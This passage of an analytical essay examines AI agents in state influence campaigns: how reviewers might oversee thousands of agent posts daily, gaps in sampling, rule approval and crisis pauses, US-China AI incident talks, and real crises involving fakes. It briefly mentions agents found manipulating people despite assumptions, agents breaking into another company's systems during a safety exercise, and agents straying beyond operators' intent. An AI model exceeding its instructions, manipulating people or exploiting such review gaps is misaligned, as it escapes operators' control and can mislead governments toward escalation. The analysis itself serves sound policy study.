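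The case is weaker evidence about unforeseen effects, because a doctor could have foreseen the main one. The planners seem not to have expected exposure. American campaigns have a poor record of staying secret. In 2022, for example, researchers exposed a network of fake accounts run by US Central Command, which had attracted few readers and became an embarrassment. Officials who approve a covert campaign assuming that nobody will trace it overlook much of the risk of escalation, because a rival must connect the campaign to the state before it can treat the messages as state policy.

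### Twenty thousand posts a day

A campaign of 1,000 accounts that each post 20 items a day produces 20,000 items a day. Reading them at 30 seconds each takes about 167 hours, or 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A state can afford that many reviewers, but keeping them attentive is harder. If one post in a thousand is seriously provocative, as in the earlier example about scale, each reviewer will see about one such post in a shift of 960. People who approve 959 harmless items in a row tend to start approving everything, which is a form of automation bias. Even if the reviewers caught 90 per cent of the 20 provocative posts each day, two would get through.

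A government has cheaper options, and each leaves a different gap.

| Method | Reviewing time a day | What it catches best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every item | 167 hours | A single provocative post | Harm from many innocent posts together, and whatever tired reviewers let through |
| Read a random 1% | 1 hour 40 minutes | A theme that has spread to hundreds of posts | Almost any single post, and the early stages of a rumour |
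| Approve the rules only | None after launch | Aims, audiences and topics that somebody thought to forbid | Whatever nobody thought of, and agents that break the rules |
| Pause when a crisis begins | None until then | New posts at the most dangerous time | Posts already in circulation, and damage done before anyone recognises the crisis |

A 1 per cent sample has a 1 per cent chance of containing any given post. Its chance of containing at least one of *n* similar posts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18 per cent for 20 posts, 63 per cent for 100 and 98 per cent for 400. Sampling is therefore much more likely to reveal a change in what the whole group is talking about than one agent's isolated insult. After 400 posts about the bridge rumour, the sample would very probably have included at least one of them, but a reviewer reading it the next morning would have seen the rumour only after the southern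 cabinet had met.

Sampling is also more useful if it isn't purely random. A reviewer could read the posts with the most replies first, because other agents are likely to copy them and a radio host might read them out. But this method could miss an agent's private message to an army officer, which might never get many replies.

Approving only the rules comes closest to what commanders already do when they approve a programme. It works for dangers that people can anticipate, such as naming a religious leader or impersonating a soldier, but asking whether anyone has heard engines near a bridge breaks no obvious rule. A rule can also become outdated, as when a campaign is allowed to discuss road safety and a road then becomes an invasion route. Approving the rules also does not show that the agents obey them. The UK's AI Security Institute assumed that its agents would not manipulate people,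 and took three days to discover that some had.

Pausing a campaign when a crisis begins looks like the best protection. In the river-valley example, a pause would have prevented the campaign entirely, because the north hired the firm only after the crisis had begun. But governments most want to influence a rival's public when doing so is most dangerous, so the officials responsible for a campaign will tend to decide that the current crisis is an exception. Someone outside the campaign would therefore have to control the pause.

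Somebody also has to decide that a crisis has begun. Under the definition used in studies of crises, this depends on what the rival's leaders perceive, which the sender may learn late. A fixed trigger, such as any exchange of fire or troop movement towards the border, would be cruder but faster. The pause also carries a small risk. If a thousand accounts fall silent on the same evening, an analyst already watching them might wonder what their owner is about to do.

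Influence campaigns that use advertisements need far less human review than campaigns that reach the same audience by having AI agents converse with strangers. One person can check an advertisement once before millions of people see it, whereas each message in a conversation reaches fewer people, so there are many more messages to check. Lawfare describes how the Pentagon's online influence work moved from foreign-language websites, the early ones openly sponsored by the US military, to an outlet that gets tens of millions of views through paid advertising. Much of the oversight problem therefore comes from the decision to have agents converse, which a government makes before it writes any rules about approval.

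### Chinese and NATO doctrine

Outsiders know much less about who approves a Chinese campaign. China's armed forces have an official concept of "three warfares" (public opinion, psychological and legal), which shows that they regard influence as a normal military task. It does not show who must approve a message or whether an agent may write one without permission.

Foreign analysts often fill the gap with interpretation. Garcia and Giordano (2026), in *Irregular Warfare, Part Two*, describe "unrestricted warfare" as Chinese doctrine that combines informational, psychological, economic and legal means. They quote no Chinese text, and the phrase is the title of a 1999 book by two Chinese air force colonels, not a binding order. Their description may still capture how some Chinese officers think, but it is not evidence that Chinese commanders supervise influence agents more loosely than American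 commanders do.

NATO publishes doctrine on psychological operations, and its procedure broadly resembles the American one. The member states' political council sets the limits for an operation, and military commanders approve messages within them. Mazzucchi, in *AI-based technologies in hybrid conflict*, concludes that NATO, the EU and European countries need to update their doctrine and process for influence operations. European governments also run much of their activity outside NATO, so an alliance rule would leave most of the decisions to them.

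The available documents therefore do not show which states control their software better. The United States has published rules and China has not published its own, but the two countries may differ more in what they publish than in how much restraint they exercise.

### Promises between governments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration concerns military AI in general, so it could cover influence agents that armed forces run. Under it, states should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train people against automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. States would need that last ability to stop a straying campaign. But the declaration is not legally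 binding, provides for no inspections, and does not apply to a firm that a foreign ministry hires.

The longest-running United Nations talks on military AI cover lethal autonomous weapons, which do not include influence software. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, which may lead to rules later, but it does not restrict any campaign now.

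The United States and China have discussed AI directly, but progress has been slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. The two governments still agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

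In November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that people must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include an agent's choice of a message in a psychological operation. He then spoke of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation", which would probably exclude influence campaigns. Without a written text, each government can adopt the version it prefers.

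### The incident channel

In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are closely matched except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. Bessent said on 10 November that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is not publicly clear whether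 the channel works yet.

The planned US-China channel for AI incidents may not cover influence campaigns. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using it would be an agent that breaks into websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An influence campaign may involve no intrusion and cause no such harm directly. The bridge rumour, for example, involved no intrusion and damaged nothing until people acted on it. Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need domestic companies to report incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports with each other.

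### Disowning a campaign

A government could still try to use such a channel to say that a campaign had departed from its orders. The message would help only if the government noticed the problem in time to act, and if the official at the channel knew about the covert campaign and had permission to admit it. In the river-valley example, the northern diplomat knew nothing, so a direct line to him would only have delivered his false denial sooner. If a contractor runs the campaign, the government may need hours to find out what the contractor has done.

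The rival would then have to believe the message, even though a state planning an attack would have reason to send the same one. Suppose that a government whose agents have strayed sends a disavowal 90 per cent of the time, and a government that ordered the provocation sends one 80 per cent of the time. A rival that begins by thinking the two explanations equally likely should move only from 50 to 53 per cent in favour of an accident:

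0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent.

A disavowal is more convincing if a guilty government would have a lot to lose by making it. The sender could hand over a list of its accounts, stop all of them within the hour and publicly correct the false claim. A state that needed the rumour to cover an attack would seldom do this, because it would lose that cover. If a guilty government would do so only 20 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. The rival can also check part of the disavowal. The southern analysts had already identified some of the firm's accounts, so they could see whether those accounts were on the list and had stopped posting.

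These figures are invented, and a real government would have other things to weigh. Handing over the list exposes methods the sender may want to reuse, and admitting to the campaign may anger the rival's public even if it reassures the cabinet. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information, which suggests that a private admission is more realistic than a public one. In the valley example, even a private admission might have kept the artillery away from the river.

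Distrust between Washington and Beijing makes it even harder for either to believe that the other's software acted without orders. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". A government that considers runaway AI a mostly theoretical problem is also unlikely to accept it as an excuse. That view may have changed during 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a safety exercise. Such incidents make the excuse more plausible, but a government that did order a campaign could also cite them.

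The excuse would also become less credible each time a state used it. A state that disowned one campaign might be believed, particularly if it showed good faith by stopping the accounts. If it disowned a third in the same year, its rival could reasonably conclude that the state either controlled the agents or did not care what they did, and might treat the next campaign as deliberate either way.

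## Influence campaigns in actual crises

False material circulates in most modern crises, and in a few of them observers can show that it reached a minister or a president. Its importance depends on who made it, whether it reached decision-makers, whether they acted on it, and what else could explain their actions. The last is the hardest to determine because a government that takes a drastic step after a false report often had other reasons to do so. A falsehood probably mattered if officials cited it when they acted, had no earlier plan to act, and changed course after being corrected.

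### A forged speech and a false threat

Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, the website of Qatar's state news agency published statements attributed to the country's emir. He appeared to praise Hamas, defend Iran and doubt that Donald Trump would last long as president. Qatar announced that night that hackers had planted the statements, but Saudi and Emirati broadcasters kept reporting them as genuine. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic relations with Qatar and closed their land, sea and air links with it.

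The forgery reached these governments, and a blockade followed within two weeks. But that July The Washington Post cited US intelligence officials as saying that senior members of the Emirati government had discussed the hack the day before it happened. The UAE denied any role, and earlier reports had blamed Russian hackers. If the officials were right, at least one of the blockading governments knew the statements were false and escalated deliberately, using them as a pretext.

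The quarrel also began long before the forgery. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar in 2014 over its support for Islamist movements. Their demands in June 2017 included closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera and a Turkish military base, which had little to do with the remarks attributed to the emir. The blockade lasted until January 2021, long after Qatar had denied the remarks. The forgery may have helped the blockading states time the blockade and win over their publics, but it probably did not cause them to impose it.

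In 2016 a false news story provoked Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, into writing on Twitter that Israel was forgetting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The story, published by a website called AWD News, claimed that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. It named the Israeli minister as Moshe Ya'alon, who had left that post seven months earlier. In 2018 Reuters linked the website to an Iranian propaganda network.

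Asif's reply mentioned the supposed threat, so it is hard to explain without the story. Israel's defence ministry denied the quotation within about a day, and Asif then wrote that Pakistan's weapons were only a deterrent. Neither country is known to have moved any forces. The denial worked because Asif had believed the story and Israel could correct it in public. Qatar issued its denial just as quickly, but it could not persuade a government that had not been deceived in the first place.

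### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India blamed Pakistan for an attack that killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. By then almost anyone could make a deepfake, a realistic fake recording of a real person. One deepfake, whose maker is unknown, showed the Pakistani military's chief spokesman apparently admitting the loss of two fighter jets. It had about 700,000 views on X, and several Indian news outlets reported the admission as genuine.

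Human journalists spread claims that were at least as wild. On the night of 8 May, Indian television channels reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi and that Islamabad was falling. Such reports could frighten or delight the public, but they were unlikely to fool commanders, who knew where their own ships and troops were. Commanders would find it harder to dismiss a false report about what the enemy plans to do next.

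The drone and missile attacks that both sides were already exchanging are enough to explain why the fighting spread to air bases on 9 and 10 May. No public evidence shows that either government cited a deepfake when it ordered an attack.

Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister and deputy prime minister, repeated a claim from a forged newspaper front page that had circulated online. He told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called Pakistan's air force the undisputed king of the skies, but the newspaper had published no such thing. Dar spoke on 15 May, five days after the ceasefire, so the forgery cannot have caused his government's conduct in the fighting. It might still matter in the next crisis if it left ministers overconfident, but nobody has shown that it did.

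The correction came from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Indian government's fact-checking unit rebutted false posts throughout the fighting, but mainly those that favoured Pakistan. A government at war has little reason to correct false stories about its own victories, so officials who rely on their own side's fact-checkers may keep the false beliefs that make them bolder.

Other countries also took advantage of the confusion. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported later that year that China had used fake accounts to spread AI-generated and video-game images of aircraft debris. The campaign apparently aimed to hurt sales of the French Rafale jets that India flies. Such a commercial campaign can inflame a crisis between two states even if its sponsor has no interest in their war.

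### The burning aircraft carrier

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The next day Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln with ballistic missiles, and pictures of the ship in flames spread online. *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, reports that US Central Command denied the claim the same day, writing that the missiles "didn't even come close". A post on X claiming that the ship had sunk still had 8 million views by midday on 2 March.

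News reports often refer to a single fake video, but fact-checkers found at least five different images and clips of burning carriers:

- Tuquero examined a clip whose aircraft and deck markings did not match the real ship. It carried the name of an Instagram account that no longer existed.
- Another clip had already supported a similar false claim in June 2025, during an earlier war between Iran and Israel. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, traced it to what appeared to be the video game Arma 3.
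- Sharon (2026), in *Iran attacks US aircraft carrier?*, found that an Instagram creator had posted a third clip in August 2025 and told his followers plainly that it was AI-generated.
- Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found a Google AI watermark on a still image.
- A clip that had been online since at least 17 March was circulating again in September, according to the fact-checker Ed Payne (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack*.

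At least two of these clips existed months before the war started, so their makers had nothing to do with it. It is mostly unknown who attached the false claims to them. Iran's government had made the underlying claim itself and kept repeating it. On 14 March, a military spokesman declared the carrier "neutralized". Someone could therefore supply false evidence for an official lie by putting a new caption on an old clip, without instructions from Tehran.

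The footage reached President Trump, who said on 16 March that he had phoned a general to ask why the Abraham Lincoln looked as if it was burning down, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026). The general told him that the ship wasn't burning and that nobody had fired a bullet at it. Trump did not say when he made the call or which video he had seen.

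If Trump's story is accurate, a fake briefly made him wonder whether the United States had lost an aircraft carrier, and one phone call resolved his doubt. But he is the only public source for the conversation, and part of his account conflicts with Central Command's statement, which acknowledged that Iran had launched missiles.

A reported attack on a carrier is also unusually easy to check. Thousands of people serve on the ship, and Robert Farley, a security scholar at the University of Kentucky, told Tuquero that people on board and on neighbouring ships would have witnessed an attack. The southern officials in the river-valley example had no such witnesses at the bridge. The United States was also already bombing Iran, so a false belief that the ship was on fire would not have turned a peaceful dispute into a war. The case is good evidence that a fake can reach the top of a government,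 but weaker evidence that a government will usually catch it in time.

### When real footage looks fake

On 15 March, Trump accused Western media, without offering evidence, of working closely with Iran to spread AI-generated falsehoods, and suggested treason charges for publications that had spread the carrier story. Cai (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*, that few Western outlets had picked up Iran's claim.

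The fake footage is a poor explanation for this part of Trump's response. He had long accused news organisations of lying, and had already called for broadcasters to lose their licences before the fakes gave him a new argument against them. The day before his response, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission had threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war.

Trump also dismissed things that were real. He wrote in his post, which the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reproduces, that Iran's "Kamikaze Boats" did not exist. Reuters had verified images of explosive-laden Iranian boats apparently attacking two fuel tankers near the Iraqi port of Basra, killing at least one crew member. Trump also called pictures of a mass rally for Iran's new supreme leader entirely AI-generated. Cai found no Western reports of the crowd of 250,000 that Trump mentioned, but Reuters and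 others had photographed real crowds in Tehran.

A government that has come to expect fakes may also dismiss a real warning, as the theory of escalation predicts. There is no sign that Trump's remark changed how the US Navy protected tankers, and naval commanders had other sources of information. But an official who publicly calls a real weapon an AI invention makes it harder for subordinates to warn him about it.

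### Where the large numbers come from

Several widely repeated figures describe how far Iran's wartime propaganda spread. The two about fake videos come from Cyabra, an Israeli company according to the American advocacy group Blue Square Alliance. Cyabra had some interest in finding a large campaign, because Israel was fighting in the war and the company sells services that detect such campaigns.

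Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) covers the first week and reports more than 37,000 pieces of "AI-generated or manipulated narratives". Blue Square Alliance's summary of the same count describes them as content promoting pro-Iran narratives, which need not have involved AI. Cyabra's *How Iran Uses AI-Generated Content to Manufacture the Illusion of American Military* (2026) covers a later wave of content about invented American casualties, with mass funerals, soldiers begging for help and grieving children. It is the original source for the figure of 47 accounts with over 40 million views.

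The most-cited figure for Iran's diplomats comes from *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war* (Sikora and Bodnar, 2026), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) gives a separate count. PolitiFact did a smaller search for fake videos of American service members.

| Original source | What it counted | Period in 2026 | Views |
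|---|---|---|---|
| Cyabra | More than 37,000 items on four platforms | 28 February to 7 March | 145 million |
| Cyabra | 47 inauthentic accounts | To 23 March | Over 40 million |
| PolitiFact | At least 11 accounts posting fake soldiers | Not given | 29.6 million |
| Sikora and Bodnar | About 150 X accounts of missions and officials | 28 February to 18 April | 896 million |
| ASL19 | 98 X accounts of embassies and consulates | 28 February to 10 May | 597 million |

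Adding these totals would count some views more than once. View counts also don't measure how many people saw the posts, since one user may see dozens, or whether anyone believed what they saw.

It is uncertain whether the 47 accounts belonged to an Iranian campaign. Cyabra inferred central direction partly because hundreds of the videos seemed to come from only two or three AI prompts. But PolitiFact points out that viral videos can earn money for their creators or lead viewers to scams, and that fake weeping soldiers had also appeared during the war in Ukraine. People who make videos for money copy whatever works, so they too might use the same prompt hundreds of times. Some of the accounts PolitiFact found labelled their videos as AI-generated. The published evidence includes no payment records or links between the accounts and Iranian officials, which would help to settle the matter.

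Sikora and Bodnar's figures have a different problem, which is that they counted 76 million shares but only 22 million likes, although people normally like posts far more often than they share them. The total for shares looks even stranger given that the most-liked post had about 216,000 likes and the most-shared one only 46,000 shares. When the diplomats reposted other people's posts, the software may have counted the shares of those posts as theirs. ASL19 found that 44 per cent of the missions' activity was reposts, and it counted only 23.2 million engagements of all kinds. The figures for views and likes are probably more reliable.

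Later accounts also gave slightly larger numbers. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) reported the 896 million views as "nearly one billion". The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) listed views, likes and shares together and wrote that engagement was more than thirty times its earlier level, but only likes rose that much, while views rose about sixteenfold.

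### Speed, scale and strategy

Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, concluded that AI had "almost certainly" made Iran's operations faster and larger but had not changed the strategy behind them. When Iran cannot match its enemies' forces, it tries to make fighting it politically damaging for them, as it did long before it had AI. The company judged that AI helped Iran most in information warfare.

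CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* reaches almost the same conclusion, based on 9,012 posts from the feeds of 19 suspicious accounts on the social network Bluesky. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers picked accounts that behaved like Iranian operations others had already described. They were bound to find familiar methods, and would have left out an operation that worked in a new way because it would have looked different. They also state that they have not established that Iran ran any of the accounts.

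Interviews provide more independent support. Analysts told Fortune (2026) that the propagandists' grasp of American politics and culture came from a government programme that had promoted stories against the United States and Israel for decades. PolitiFact likewise describes a long history of fake news websites and hacking.

The main contrary evidence is a change in style. CFR describes a shift from religious imagery and martyr posters towards entertainment, and Sikora and Bodnar call the change in Iran's messaging a "stark reversal". Before the war, researchers had often thought Iran's messaging crude and ineffective. During the war, the Iranian embassy in Tajikistan shared an AI-generated video of Jesus slapping Trump into a pit of fire, which received 24.1 million views. But mocking the American president was still meant to make the war unpopular, so Iran's strategy stayed the same even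 though its tone changed.

It is also unclear how much of the new reach came from AI. Iran's diplomats and officials posted about 10,500 times in the 50 days before the war and 40,000 times in its first 50 days, while their average views per post rose from about 5,200 to 22,400. The increases in posts and in views per post therefore contributed about equally to the growth in reach, and the war itself must have drawn some of the attention.

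Some of the most popular posts did not need AI. When Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys." The joke received 6.9 million views and more than 93,000 likes. Iran's embassy in South Africa shared an AI-generated video, made by a German content creator, of Trump singing about a blockade. It received more views, 8.8 million, but only 58,000 likes. Two posts are too few to show whether AI generally makes content more or less popular.

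Recorded Future's claim about speed is plausible, but part of the evidence comes from the producers themselves. Explosive Media, the group behind a series of videos with Lego-style characters, said that AI let it finish a two-minute film in about 24 hours. It presents itself as independent, though a representative has called the Iranian regime a "customer". Another network switched from posting about Scottish independence to supporting Iran within a day of the first strikes. AI may have helped, but people can also change topics that quickly without it. Nobody has compared either operation with a similar one that did not use AI.

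The fabricated battlefield victories may have been the less effective part of the effort. CSIS found that Bluesky posts about Iranian strength and suffering, some true and some invented, had about 35 per cent fewer reposts than posts on other subjects, while posts that played on divisions within Western countries had 41 per cent more. More negative posts spread further, but openly abusive ones did not. An AI agent that optimised for reposts on Bluesky would probably post less about burning carriers and more about petrol prices and accusations of corruption, which seem less likely to alarm a military commander.

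On the evidence so far, Recorded Future is probably right about strategy and scale, but its judgement does not settle whether AI systems develop an operational logic of their own. A state can keep the same doctrine for decades while one of its AI agents changes subject every night to get more replies. Recorded Future had no access to instructions or logs that would reveal this, and Iran's internet blackouts hid much other evidence.

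Some older methods also look more dangerous than the new ones. During the June 2025 war, a Hebrew-language account called Attack Alarm posed as an Israeli missile-warning service. In 2026 it stopped posing as one and posted pro-Iranian material. A false missile warning needs only a sentence of text, and within minutes it could make people run for shelter or officials prepare to retaliate.

Factnameh's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* reports that Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, also posted openly, claiming on his own X account that more than 500 American troops had died. PolitiFact puts the number killed by 15 April at 13.

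### Publics and governments

High view counts do not show that a campaign changed opinion, though they encourage people to assume it did. Sikora and Bodnar go further than their data allow when they write that the diplomats' posts helped internet users forget or ignore Iran's human rights abuses. They measured what people viewed, liked and shared, but surveyed no one. Many people may have enjoyed a joke about Trump without thinking any better of the government that told it.

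CSIS cites polling in which 61 per cent of Americans disapproved of the war, but real casualties, higher fuel prices and existing views of the president could also have contributed to this. Measuring the effect of propaganda would require comparing similar people who did and did not see it, preferably with their opinions recorded beforehand, and none of these studies made such a comparison.

A government may not change course even if a campaign changes opinion. CSIS reports that three days before the first strikes, Graphika detected a coordinated campaign that warned of the high cost of war and exaggerated Iran's capabilities. The United States attacked anyway. This is only weak evidence that such warnings fail, because the campaign had little time to work and its sponsor is uncertain.

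Timing could also make propaganda look more powerful than it was. Engagement with Iranian diplomatic accounts peaked on 5 and 7 April, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. The crisis could have produced both the memes and the diplomacy. ASL19's chart fits that explanation better than the idea that the memes helped to end the fighting, because attention surged when the military danger grew, including when Trump threatened Iran's infrastructure. Many of the most popular posts were replies to his threats.

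The clearest case of a message from this network leading a foreign government to act occurred in Britain. The Iranian embassy in London used its Telegram channel to invite Iranians in Britain to join a campaign called Jan-Fada, "The Devoted", and register their support for the Islamic Republic. On 28 April the Foreign Office summoned the ambassador, called the content "completely unacceptable", and warned that people could interpret such messages as encouraging violence.

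The Foreign Office referred to the post itself, which is strong evidence that the post prompted the summons. But the post came from an official channel, and no available evidence indicates that AI wrote it or that anyone exceeded their instructions. ASL19 could not establish who ultimately directs the missions' messaging. The response was also mild, since summoning an ambassador is an ordinary way to complain and gives the other government a chance to explain or withdraw what it said. If the campaign had been covert, Britain would have had no obvious person to summon.

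### Has a straying AI system caused an escalation?

Nobody has publicly traced an escalation between states to an AI system that acted beyond its operator's intent. The forgeries of 2016 and 2017 came before modern language models. People used AI to make some of the fakes in 2025 and 2026, but no published evidence shows that software spread them against its operators' wishes. US officials described an Iranian network run by AI agents, but did not claim that the agents had exceeded their instructions. Grok gave wrong answers about footage from the war in June 2025, but no government is known to have acted on them.

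This negative finding is weak because the relevant records are secret. To prove such a case, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and logs from one government or its contractor, and records from the other government showing which posts officials saw and how they discussed them. The first government would have to admit to a covert campaign, and the second to having been fooled. The two would probably still be enemies, and the contractor might well have deleted the logs.

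The known cases of officials fooled by fakes are probably unrepresentative too, because they involve officials who spoke publicly. Asif replied on Twitter, Dar spoke in the Senate, and Trump told reporters about his phone call. If a defence minister raised an air base's alert level because of a false post and lowered it the next morning without telling the public, there would be no public trace. A rival might still notice the alert and respond without learning the reason for it.

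Even complete archives would not show what a government would have done without the false material. Historians can partly infer this by looking for plans that predate the material, as American intelligence officials apparently did in the Qatari case, or by comparing what officials believed before and after they saw it. The material's effect is especially hard to isolate during an active war, because both sides already have many reasons to escalate and have crossed most of the important thresholds. Crises that stop short of war would be more informative, but governments and journalists record them in less detail.

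A calculation with invented figures shows how little the absence of a documented case proves. Suppose that agents that stray from their instructions cause an escalation in one crisis out of 20, and that investigators manage to prove it one time in ten. Each crisis then has a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a documented case. After 20 such crises, the chance of having none would still be about 90 per cent:

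0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Twenty crises without a documented case should only slightly reassure an observer who began by thinking it equally likely that the risk was 5 per cent per crisis or zero. The probability of zero risk would rise from 50 per cent to about 53. So far there have been far fewer than 20 crises in which states could have used such agents.
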